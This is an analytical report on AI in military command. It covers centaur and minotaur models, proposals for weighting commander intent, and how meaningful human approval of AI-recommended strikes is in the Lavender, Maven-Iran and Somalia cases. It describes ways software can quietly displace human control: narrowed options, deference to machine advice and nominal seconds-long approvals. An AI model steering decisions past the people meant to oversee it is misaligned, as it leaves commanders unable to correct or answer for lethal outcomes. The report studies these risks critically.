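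Warehouses show a similar gap. In October 2026 Amazon had more than a million robots, but only a few thousand arms that could pick up goods or parcels, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In early 2025 one type of arm, Vulcan, succeeded in 90.9 per cent of the picks it attempted, but it passed about 19 per cent of requests to people because it could not plan how to do them. If it attempted all the rest, it completed about 73 per cent of requests. Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026. It announced a multi-arm system called Blue Jay in October 2025 but had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025).

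Humanoid robots could change this, but in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, Parakilas (2026) judges that their use in combat is at an early stage. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, called for a humanoid robot to achieve a first confirmed battlefield result within six months.

The premise about robots has therefore held up fairly well, but Ukraine's robots also count against the conclusion. A person decides where the robot goes and the robot hauls the load, which makes the team a centaur. But better robots would not necessarily produce more centaurs. Sparrow and Henschke warn that the software a robot needs to cope with mud and rubble could also make machines better at command. In that case, machines would replace the humans who form the minotaur's body and would still be in command.

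### Speed, and advice that works like an order

Sparrow and Henschke take the argument about speed from Thomas Adams, who wrote in 2001, before current AI, that faster combat might leave armed forces little choice but to hand many decisions to machines. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, also expects AI to push war beyond the speed of human thought, but concludes that the commander's intent will then become decisive.

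The benefit of a faster decision depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a headquarters needs 20 minutes to choose a target and a gun crew needs an hour to move into range. Software that chooses in one minute cuts the total from 80 minutes to 61, or by about a quarter. Against an incoming missile, the decision may take up nearly all the available time. In the 2023 U.S. Army War College podcast, Sparrow likewise expected machines to take over command functions in the air and under the sea long before robots took over infantry combat. He added that a force may adopt AI command because of what it thinks the enemy is doing, so even a mistaken belief about the enemy's speed could lead to its adoption.

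The evidence on whether people defer to machine advice is mixed. Military personnel in the Israeli targeting experiment were more reluctant to approve strikes based on information from software than from a human officer, so soldiers do not defer to machines automatically. But Sparrow and Henschke also give a reason to defer that does not depend on automation bias. If the machine is right more often than the soldier, and can draw on sensors that the soldier can't, then overruling it puts other people at risk. Deferring would then be sensible, and the machine would still be directing the team.

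The ability to overrule a machine may also decline with disuse. Sparrow doubts that human generals would keep their skills if machines fought the real wars. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, which reliance on AI erodes. This is plausible, but showing it would require testing the same officers over many years. An army could slow any decline by making staff plan some exercises without the software.

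### What it means to be in charge

A commander can have full legal authority but little effect on the result, so Sparrow wants people to look at how a system works in practice, whatever the official hierarchy. A case from the war with Iran, described in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), shows how much influence software can have without any authority. According to CNN, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake.

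That case also shows why influence alone is too weak a test of who is in charge. A lying informer could have caused the same operation, but nobody would say the informer commanded the navy. People set the aim of stopping the shipment and called off the operation. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) suggests thinking of people who work with opaque AI as handlers. A search dog chooses the path and the handler follows, but the handler decided what to search for and can call the dog back. Being in charge seems to depend on whether the result would change if the person wanted something different.

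Sparrow and Henschke concede that the answer also depends on who counts as part of the team. An infantry squad that takes orders from an AI squad leader is a minotaur, but the company it belongs to may be a centaur if a human officer commands the AI. Even an AI general would presumably receive its war aims from civilian leaders. In the podcast, Sparrow compared this to Uber, where an algorithm tells drivers where to go while people run the company.

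This concession weakens the prediction, because one army could be both a minotaur and a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke themselves call the contrast overdrawn. Part of their disagreement with Scharre also disappears, since he mostly considers operators and commanders while they mostly consider the soldiers below. The question still matters, because having a human at the top does little for a soldier whom software orders across an open field, and that human doesn't control much if the only instruction to the software was to win.

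### The ethics of taking orders from a machine

Sparrow and Henschke think the moral case for minotaurs is strong. Software that tracks every friendly unit could prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. Commanders have a duty not to expose troops to unnecessary risk, and a machine that finds threats sooner would help them meet that duty. A country fighting for a just cause also has a moral reason to field the most effective force it can.

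Their first objection concerns respect for persons. Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat each other merely as tools, and it is hard to see how a machine could show a soldier that respect. The second comes from republicanism in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary, because the machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons. The third objection concerns responsibility. Parents whose child died following a machine's order will want to know whom to blame, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to name a human further up the chain of command. That would settle the legal question, but it could mean blaming an officer who had almost no influence on the order.

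They answer the objections about respect and arbitrary power by pointing out that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and military necessity sometimes requires orders that no commander could justify by the soldiers' own interests. Taking orders from a machine may therefore be less morally unusual than it sounds.

The reply answers the objection about respect better than the one about arbitrary power. A court can make a human officer explain an order and can punish one who wasted lives. Software can produce a written reason, but it may not be the real one. The appeal to consent is also incomplete, because volunteers who agreed to obey officers may not have agreed to obey software, and conscripts may have agreed to neither.

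Even after this reply, a worry remains that putting people under a machine's command seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people. Sparrow and Henschke take this intuition seriously, but point out that if it is wrong for machines to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how it could be right for machines to kill them. A government that rejected minotaurs on principle would therefore have trouble defending autonomous weapons.

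Evidence could answer some of the fear that AI generals would waste lives. If machine command led to three deaths in operations where human command led to five, the claim that machines are careless with lives would fail. People could still object that no machine should make such decisions, but a government that acted on that objection would be accepting two more deaths.

They predict this outcome but do not recommend it. Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and said in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that more and more targeting decisions would pass to machines "unless people band together to stop it".

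### Scharre's answers

Scharre agreed in the 2023 debate that presumably nobody wanted a minotaur force. His main answer was that people choose how to use a technology. China and the United States both have facial recognition, for example, but they use it very differently.

He also observed that armed forces had been slow to adopt AI, but considered it an open question what they would do next. One defence secretary had called AI his top priority, yet it received about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Navies resisted the change from sail to steam partly because working the rigging was what made someone a sailor, and officers might defend their own role in the same way. Scharre considers decisions about force the essence of the military profession, and said that some of the people he had met who were most conservative about autonomy were officers who did not want to give up those decisions.

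Sparrow had seen similar reluctance. When he asked people who expected AI to outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, few said yes. But he expected soldiers to adopt threat warnings and targeting tools quickly, because these save their lives. He also distrusted the promise that machines will take over only the dull work, calling it a sales pitch.

Adoption has sped up since then. More than 100,000 people now have access to Maven, and the Pentagon has requested almost $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Scharre's point about choice still stands, although a country that fears defeat may feel it has little choice. Professional pride gives only partial protection, because an officer who would never give up the decision to fire may hardly notice letting a machine draw up the list of targets.

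### Whoever picks the three plans

Suppose there are 40 workable plans for destroying the missile launcher, and ten of them keep every bomb at least 300 metres from the farmhouse. The software shows the commander three. If it chooses those three without regard to the farmhouse, the chance that none of them spares it is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 0.41

In about two cases out of five, a commander who would have chosen to protect the farmhouse never gets the option.

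Earlier automated choices can remove options too. If software sent the second drone north an hour ago to save fuel, the commander can't use it now to take another look at the truck. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (May 2026) that by the time a human is asked to approve a strike, an AI may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human little to decide. Requiring approval at every step would restore those choices, but the speed gained from automation would be lost.

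Human staffs also narrow the options, but a commander can ask an officer what else the staff considered. Software could provide the same information if it saved the plans it rejected.

### Building the commander's preferences in

Annett and Giordano want commanders to shape the options before the software produces them. Under their proposal, Synthesized Command and Control, people would translate the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into constraints and weights that apply to everything the software does.

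They describe the weights by borrowing from signal processing. Slow-changing matters, such as policy and the aim of the operation, count as low frequencies. Quick reactions to local events count as high frequencies. In its simplest form, the idea is

S(ƒ) = W(ƒ) × A(ƒ)

where A is how strongly the software would respond to matters of frequency ƒ without guidance, W is the weight that people have set, and S is the resulting behaviour. Suppose a drone has orders to watch a supply road, which the software scores at 0.5, and a truck drives past, which it would score at 0.8. With no weighting, the drone chases the truck. If the commander gives long-term aims a weight of 1 and sudden opportunities a weight of 0.3, the truck's score falls to 0.24 and the drone stays over the road.

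The proposal addresses the right problem. A commander who had told the software to always include a plan that protects the farmhouse, if one exists, would not face the two-in-five chance of missing that plan.

But how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. An ambulance stopping beside the truck is also a sudden event, so a rule that gives sudden events less weight would give the ambulance less weight. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to vary with the context, but the software then has to recognise the context, which it may fail to do. A fixed constraint against firing near ambulances would be safer, though the software would still have to recognise an ambulance.

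Authority would also move to whoever sets the weights. Annett and Giordano accept this and want responsibility to cover the design as well as the individual decision. A brigade commander who inherits weights that a contractor chose two years earlier gains no control without being able to read them, change them and see how the changes affect the proposed plans. The idea is still a sketch, as Annett and Giordano report no trial and use S for the system's behaviour in one place and for supervisory constraints in another.

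### The neocentaur

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College propose a "neocentaur" model, which varies the partnership between human and machine with the level of war. They intend it to prevent what they call minotaur drift, in which an army gradually leaves the thinking to tools it bought as aids.

At the strategic level, where leaders decide what a war is for, people would work with hybrid AI that combines a language model with explicit rules, and nobody would tolerate drift towards machine direction. At lower levels, commanders could let machines direct, but only as a deliberate choice. Barry and Wilcox see the greatest danger in division and corps headquarters, which have to follow the fighting and plan ahead at the same time. An operations officer told them that when staff are short of people or experience, it is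 often easier "to edit than create".

They favour deterministic tools for these headquarters, which always produce the same output from the same input. One such tool might calculate the time and fuel that a brigade needs to travel from an airfield to its objective. They say this takes a talented planner several hours and would take hybrid AI seconds. They would keep purely generative tools away from planning and supply staff because they expect those tools to suppress original ideas. They would give small units AI help with information, since robots still struggle to move as infantry do.

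Matching the tool to the job is sensible, but a deterministic tool can repeat the same error every time, as the weapon-pairing software that did not account for cloud would on every cloudy day. Consistent tools may also increase the drift, because people check a dependable machine less. Separating staff sections has limits too. If the intelligence section uses AI to choose which targets it reports, the planners work from a list that a machine has narrowed, whatever software they use.

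Barry and Wilcox also assert that generative AI cannot reason about the unknown as a commander must. That claim was stronger when language models mostly rearranged familiar text. They say that the model has been tested in classrooms and wargames and that experienced wargamers have validated the technology, but they give no results. They call for more experiments at division and corps level.

### Telling a centaur from a minotaur

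An inspector could learn more from a unit's habits than from its organisation chart. The table lists some signs to look for.

| What to check | Suggests a centaur | Suggests a minotaur |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | People set them and change them during the operation | The software proposes them and people sign |
| Options | Staff can add a plan and see which ones the software dropped | Staff choose from a fixed list |
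| Overruling | Vetoes keep pace with the machine's known errors | Vetoes become rare while errors do not |
| Explanations | Officers must justify accepting advice as well as rejecting it | Only a rejection needs a written reason |
| Stopping | The unit can switch the system off and carry on | The unit cannot work without it |

How often a reviewer overrules a machine means little by itself. A reviewer who overrules 1 per cent of its advice could be catching every error if the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, but misses at least nine-tenths of the errors if it is right 90 per cent of the time. A falling rate is a warning only if the machine has not improved, so the unit has to measure its accuracy too.

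To test whether the commander or the machine sets the goals, an army could run the same 20 exercises with two commanders, one ordered to save a bridge and the other to advance as fast as possible. If both approve the same plan in 18 of them, their aims are having little effect. The test only works in situations with more than one sensible plan.

The power to stop a system is also easy to overstate. A warehouse worker can refuse an instruction but cannot find the goods without the software. A headquarters could measure its own dependence by switching its system off during an exercise and timing how long the staff take to resume work by hand. If they need six hours to rebuild the target list, the commander is unlikely to switch the system off during a battle.

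## Human approval of strikes: what it requires and what recent wars show

Governments usually respond to the worry that machines are in charge by saying that a person approves every strike. The value of that assurance depends on what the person knows, how long they have to decide, and what happens if they refuse.

### Two phrases for human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 during the debate over autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where an operator presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit.

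The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The system's behavior must depend on the relevant human reasons, so if a farmhouse is a reason not to fire, its presence has to change the outcome. The outcome must also be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for using it. A person could click "approve" on every strike without meeting either condition, while someone who set tight limits on a weapon before releasing it might meet both.

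The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, according to Just Security. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, American diplomats described theirs as deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun defending a base from mortar rounds allows much less judgement than a bombing planned over several weeks. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a particular strike fell short of the standard.

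### Directive 3000.09 and software that only recommends

The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing and requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. The review exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

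The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there seemed to be no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the update. Congress may also add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval of such rules in July, but that approval did not make them law.

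It is doubtful that the 2023 text covers the Maven Smart System. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not fire weapons. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators" and ranking targets that people have selected. The directive would clearly cover software that did this inside a missile launcher. If the same software runs on a headquarters map and sends its results to many different weapons, whether the directive applies depends on whether the map counts as part of each weapon.

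CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the term "autonomous weapon system" to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a drone or commands one. This would close a gap, but perhaps not the one that matters most today. If an officer has to click before anything fires, the software does not engage targets without human intervention, so the core of the new definition would still exclude it. A rule for software that recommends targets would have to set standards for the approval itself, such as what the officer must have seen before clicking.

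The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Bombing a clinic because it is still marked as a barracks is a different kind of mistake, since the bomb hits the building the officer intended to attack.

Other policies do apply to Maven. The June memorandum requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system's outcomes. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command. But the sentence that makes commanders accountable refers to obligations about free speech, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. It does not mention foreign civilians whom a strike might kill, so accountability for harm to them has to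 come from the law of war.

### What the law requires of the person approving

The most detailed rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its main targeting rules still bind them as customary law, which applies to states whatever treaties they have joined. Three duties matter most when approving strikes.

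- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Since 2023 the Pentagon's own manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not go ahead if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
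- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Software can help with distinction by finding a missile launcher, and with precautions by finding a farmhouse near it. Proportionality is harder to hand over because there is no agreed scale for weighing a destroyed launcher against civilian deaths, so a program that labels a strike "proportionate" is applying a scale that somebody chose.

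The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, holds that these duties belong to people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. It wanted limits on the targets, duration, area and situations of use for all other autonomous weapons. It accepts that decision-support software may inform a decision, but wants people to make the legal judgements and to have enough time to do so. It has not called for a ban on such software, which can also protect civilians by showing where they are.

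States met in November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would probably not cover Maven, because the definition under discussion requires a single system both to select and to strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

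A mistaken strike is not necessarily a crime. Attackers are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not break the law. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, but not ordinary carelessness, in cases of attacks on civilians. Commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing.

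In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the building for one that the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. No AI was involved, so AI did not create the problem of deadly mistakes for which nobody is found guilty of a war crime.

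Software could widen that gap by involving more people in a mistake. An analyst enters a building in a database, a contractor's program ranks it, and an officer approves it. Each person involved has some reason to think that someone else checked, and perhaps none of them is reckless. The state is still responsible for what its forces do, and it can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. An officer who knows that a tenth of the targets are wrong and approves them without looking at the evidence is in a much weaker legal position than one who makes an honest mistake.

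### What approval needs

The duties in law suggest four conditions for an approval that does more than produce a record.

The reviewer needs enough time to verify the target and consider who is nearby. This may take seconds for a tank firing in an open field but could take hours for an apartment building.

A reviewer needs independent information, because the software's label alone gives them little to check. For the truck under the trees, this might be the original video or a patrol's report, but not a second screen showing the same track.

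**Competence.** The reviewer must be able to interpret the picture, know how this software tends to fail, and understand the law. They do not need to understand how the network reached its conclusion if they have other good evidence for it. Training must also address automation bias.

The law requires attackers to cancel some strikes, so a reviewer must be able to refuse a strike without having to find a replacement target or explain a missed quota. An army can get some idea of whether reviewers can do so by checking its records for how often they refused, why, and what happened to them afterwards.

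A reviewer needs time, current information and the authority to refuse a strike, and lacking any one of these can make the others nearly useless. Someone who spends an hour studying an old database entry will not learn from it that the barracks has become a clinic, and even a reviewer who knows about the clinic cannot protect anyone in it if they aren't allowed to reject the strike.

### Gaza: the Lavender reports

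The most detailed allegations of empty approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

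According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. After that, reviewers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and reviewing dozens a day. Another program signalled when a marked man had entered his family home, where the army often bombed him.

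An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that 3,700 out of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, though the true number could have been higher or lower. The officers said commanders changed the score at which a person was marked. Lowering it to get more targets would normally produce more mistakes. There was also no firm definition of a militant. The officers recalled that the system sometimes picked out police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

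Checking that a target is male catches very few of those mistakes. If a man has a militant's old phone, the reviewer hears a man's voice and approves the strike. Spending more than 20 seconds on the same check would not have fixed this, because the reviewer was confirming the target's sex rather than whether he was a militant. The officers also described pressure from above to produce more targets, which may have limited their freedom to refuse.

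The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a directive may require an independent check that officers under pressure do not carry out. But six anonymous officers' accounts are not enough to establish how common the 20-second review was, and the military has not published review times.

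Later reporting supports part of the earlier account. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike. It also found that the army often estimated how many people were left in a building from phone use across the wider neighbourhood. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but maintained that its methods were lawful. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that several of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and risked breaching the laws of war. Neither organisation timed the reviews or independently measured Lavender's error rate.

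The estimate from phone use matters as much as the label. Suppose phone data suggest that three-quarters of a district's residents have fled. On average, a building that housed 40 people would have 10 left, but families who fled other buildings may have moved into this one. An officer who sees only the estimate cannot judge proportionality properly, however carefully they think.

In August 2025 the Guardian and the same two outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. The Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 per cent. The military disputed the figures, and the database would omit unidentified fighters. The death toll also includes people killed by shelling and in ground combat, so the percentage reflects the war as a whole and is weak evidence about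 Lavender in particular.

A shortage of staff would not fully explain 20-second reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Working eight hours a day, 51 people could finish the longer reviews in a month. A large army could probably assign that many people, but it would also need enough evidence on each name to justify a 20-minute review.

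### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

US Central Command reported striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported that Maven, then still using Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

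No public evidence shows that Cooper was wrong. But his statement would be true whether an officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a target, and Cooper did not say which was closer to actual practice.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people can work in parallel, so each target could get more than 86 seconds of thought. The table illustrates how much time each target would get with different numbers of reviewers. It is not a finding about how American forces worked in Iran.

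| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Staff needed with eight-hour shifts | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 15 | 7 minutes |
| 14 | 42 | 20 minutes |
| 42 | 126 | 1 hour |

The time available to review each target depends on staffing and preparation as well as tempo. Fourteen people on continuous duty could spend about 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets. If staff had already reviewed 900 of them in the weeks before the war, the same 14 people could spend more than three hours on each of the other 100, provided those arrived at an even rate.

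One weakness of the table is that it assumes any reviewer can give final approval. If one commander has to approve every strike, that commander still has 86 seconds for each, even working without sleep. The staff could refer only the difficult cases to the commander. With 50 of those a day, the commander would have almost half an hour for each, but would then depend on the staff or the software to identify them.

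Preparation can also lead to errors, because information goes out of date. The school strike mentioned earlier seems to have been a mistake of this kind. On the first day of the war, a missile hit the girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, many of them children. The New York Times reported in March that the preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had prepared the target's coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door.

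A school is a fixed target, so lack of time was probably not the problem. The decision to strike lacked a current, independent source, which someone could have checked weeks earlier. The mistake could have happened without AI, but a faster system would make such mistakes more dangerous, because a headquarters that strikes ten times as many targets from the same database will use ten times as many outdated entries.

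Suppose 20 of the 1,000 entries on a target list are out of date, and a reviewer with a recent picture would notice 16 of them. At five minutes per picture, checking all 1,000 takes about 83 hours, or six hours for a team of 14. Spending 20 minutes rereading each entry without a new picture would take four times as long and might catch none of the outdated ones. Using software to request new pictures for the oldest entries therefore seems more useful than using it to rank targets faster.

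There is very little public evidence on whether the people approving strikes in the Iran campaign were competent to judge them or free to refuse. The case of the analyst's false report about nuclear parts on a Chinese ship provides a little favourable evidence, because somebody was able to stop that operation when the aircraft were already in the air. To judge the rest of the campaign, outsiders would need to know how many proposed targets people rejected, and Central Command has not published that figure with its count of targets struck.

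### Somalia: what changed after Maven arrived

Somalia, unlike Gaza and Iran, allows a comparison of strikes before and after the software came into use. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) was published in The Intercept on 18 November with Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. It relies on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's computer vision reached the American special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, and compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures in the first, second and fourth rows of this table, and the third follows from them.

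| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher average per strike.

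The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance. The published fractions are consistent with 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153. With those counts, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Maven's supporters would expect the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster. But The Intercept names several other strong explanations. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without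 any software.

The dates make it hard to separate the causes. Trump made the designation in March 2017, so the looser rules already applied for about the last eight months of the "before" period. Monthly strike counts would help. If strikes rose in the spring of 2017, the rules are the more likely cause. If they rose only after December, Maven becomes a more plausible cause, though the delegation of authority might still explain the change.

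The counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including strikes, such as those Airwars uses, can lead trackers to attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. It also notes that the United States has a history of passing off its own covert strikes as someone else's, which would make the count too low. Wrongly attributing strikes to the United States could create a false rise only if it became more common after 2017.

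Official figures are a poor substitute. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that US Africa Command tracked seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command publicly acknowledged far fewer casualties than outside groups counted.

Airwars and The Intercept conclude that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. They do not claim to have shown that it caused the deaths. The figures support their conclusion but do not rule out that Maven prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but included no figures. The article carried no response from the Pentagon.

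According to Manson's book, the first Maven models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. Those figures may not show how often the software was wrong in Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. This suggests that supervision was looser there, which would affect the quality of human approval however accurate the models were.

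The totals don't show how people approved the strikes, but one case from Syria gives more detail. In October 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

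A human made that decision, and the software apparently worked, since there was a vehicle. But a vehicle near a raid may carry enemy reinforcements or labourers from an olive press, and detecting the vehicle could not show which. The commander needed other evidence about who was inside but had little time to get it, and the other sensors were pointed elsewhere. The commander may have had such evidence that the military has kept secret.

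A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could provide the data, because it classifies which strikes the algorithms assisted (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The public record is also becoming less detailed. Africa Command counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, but in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).
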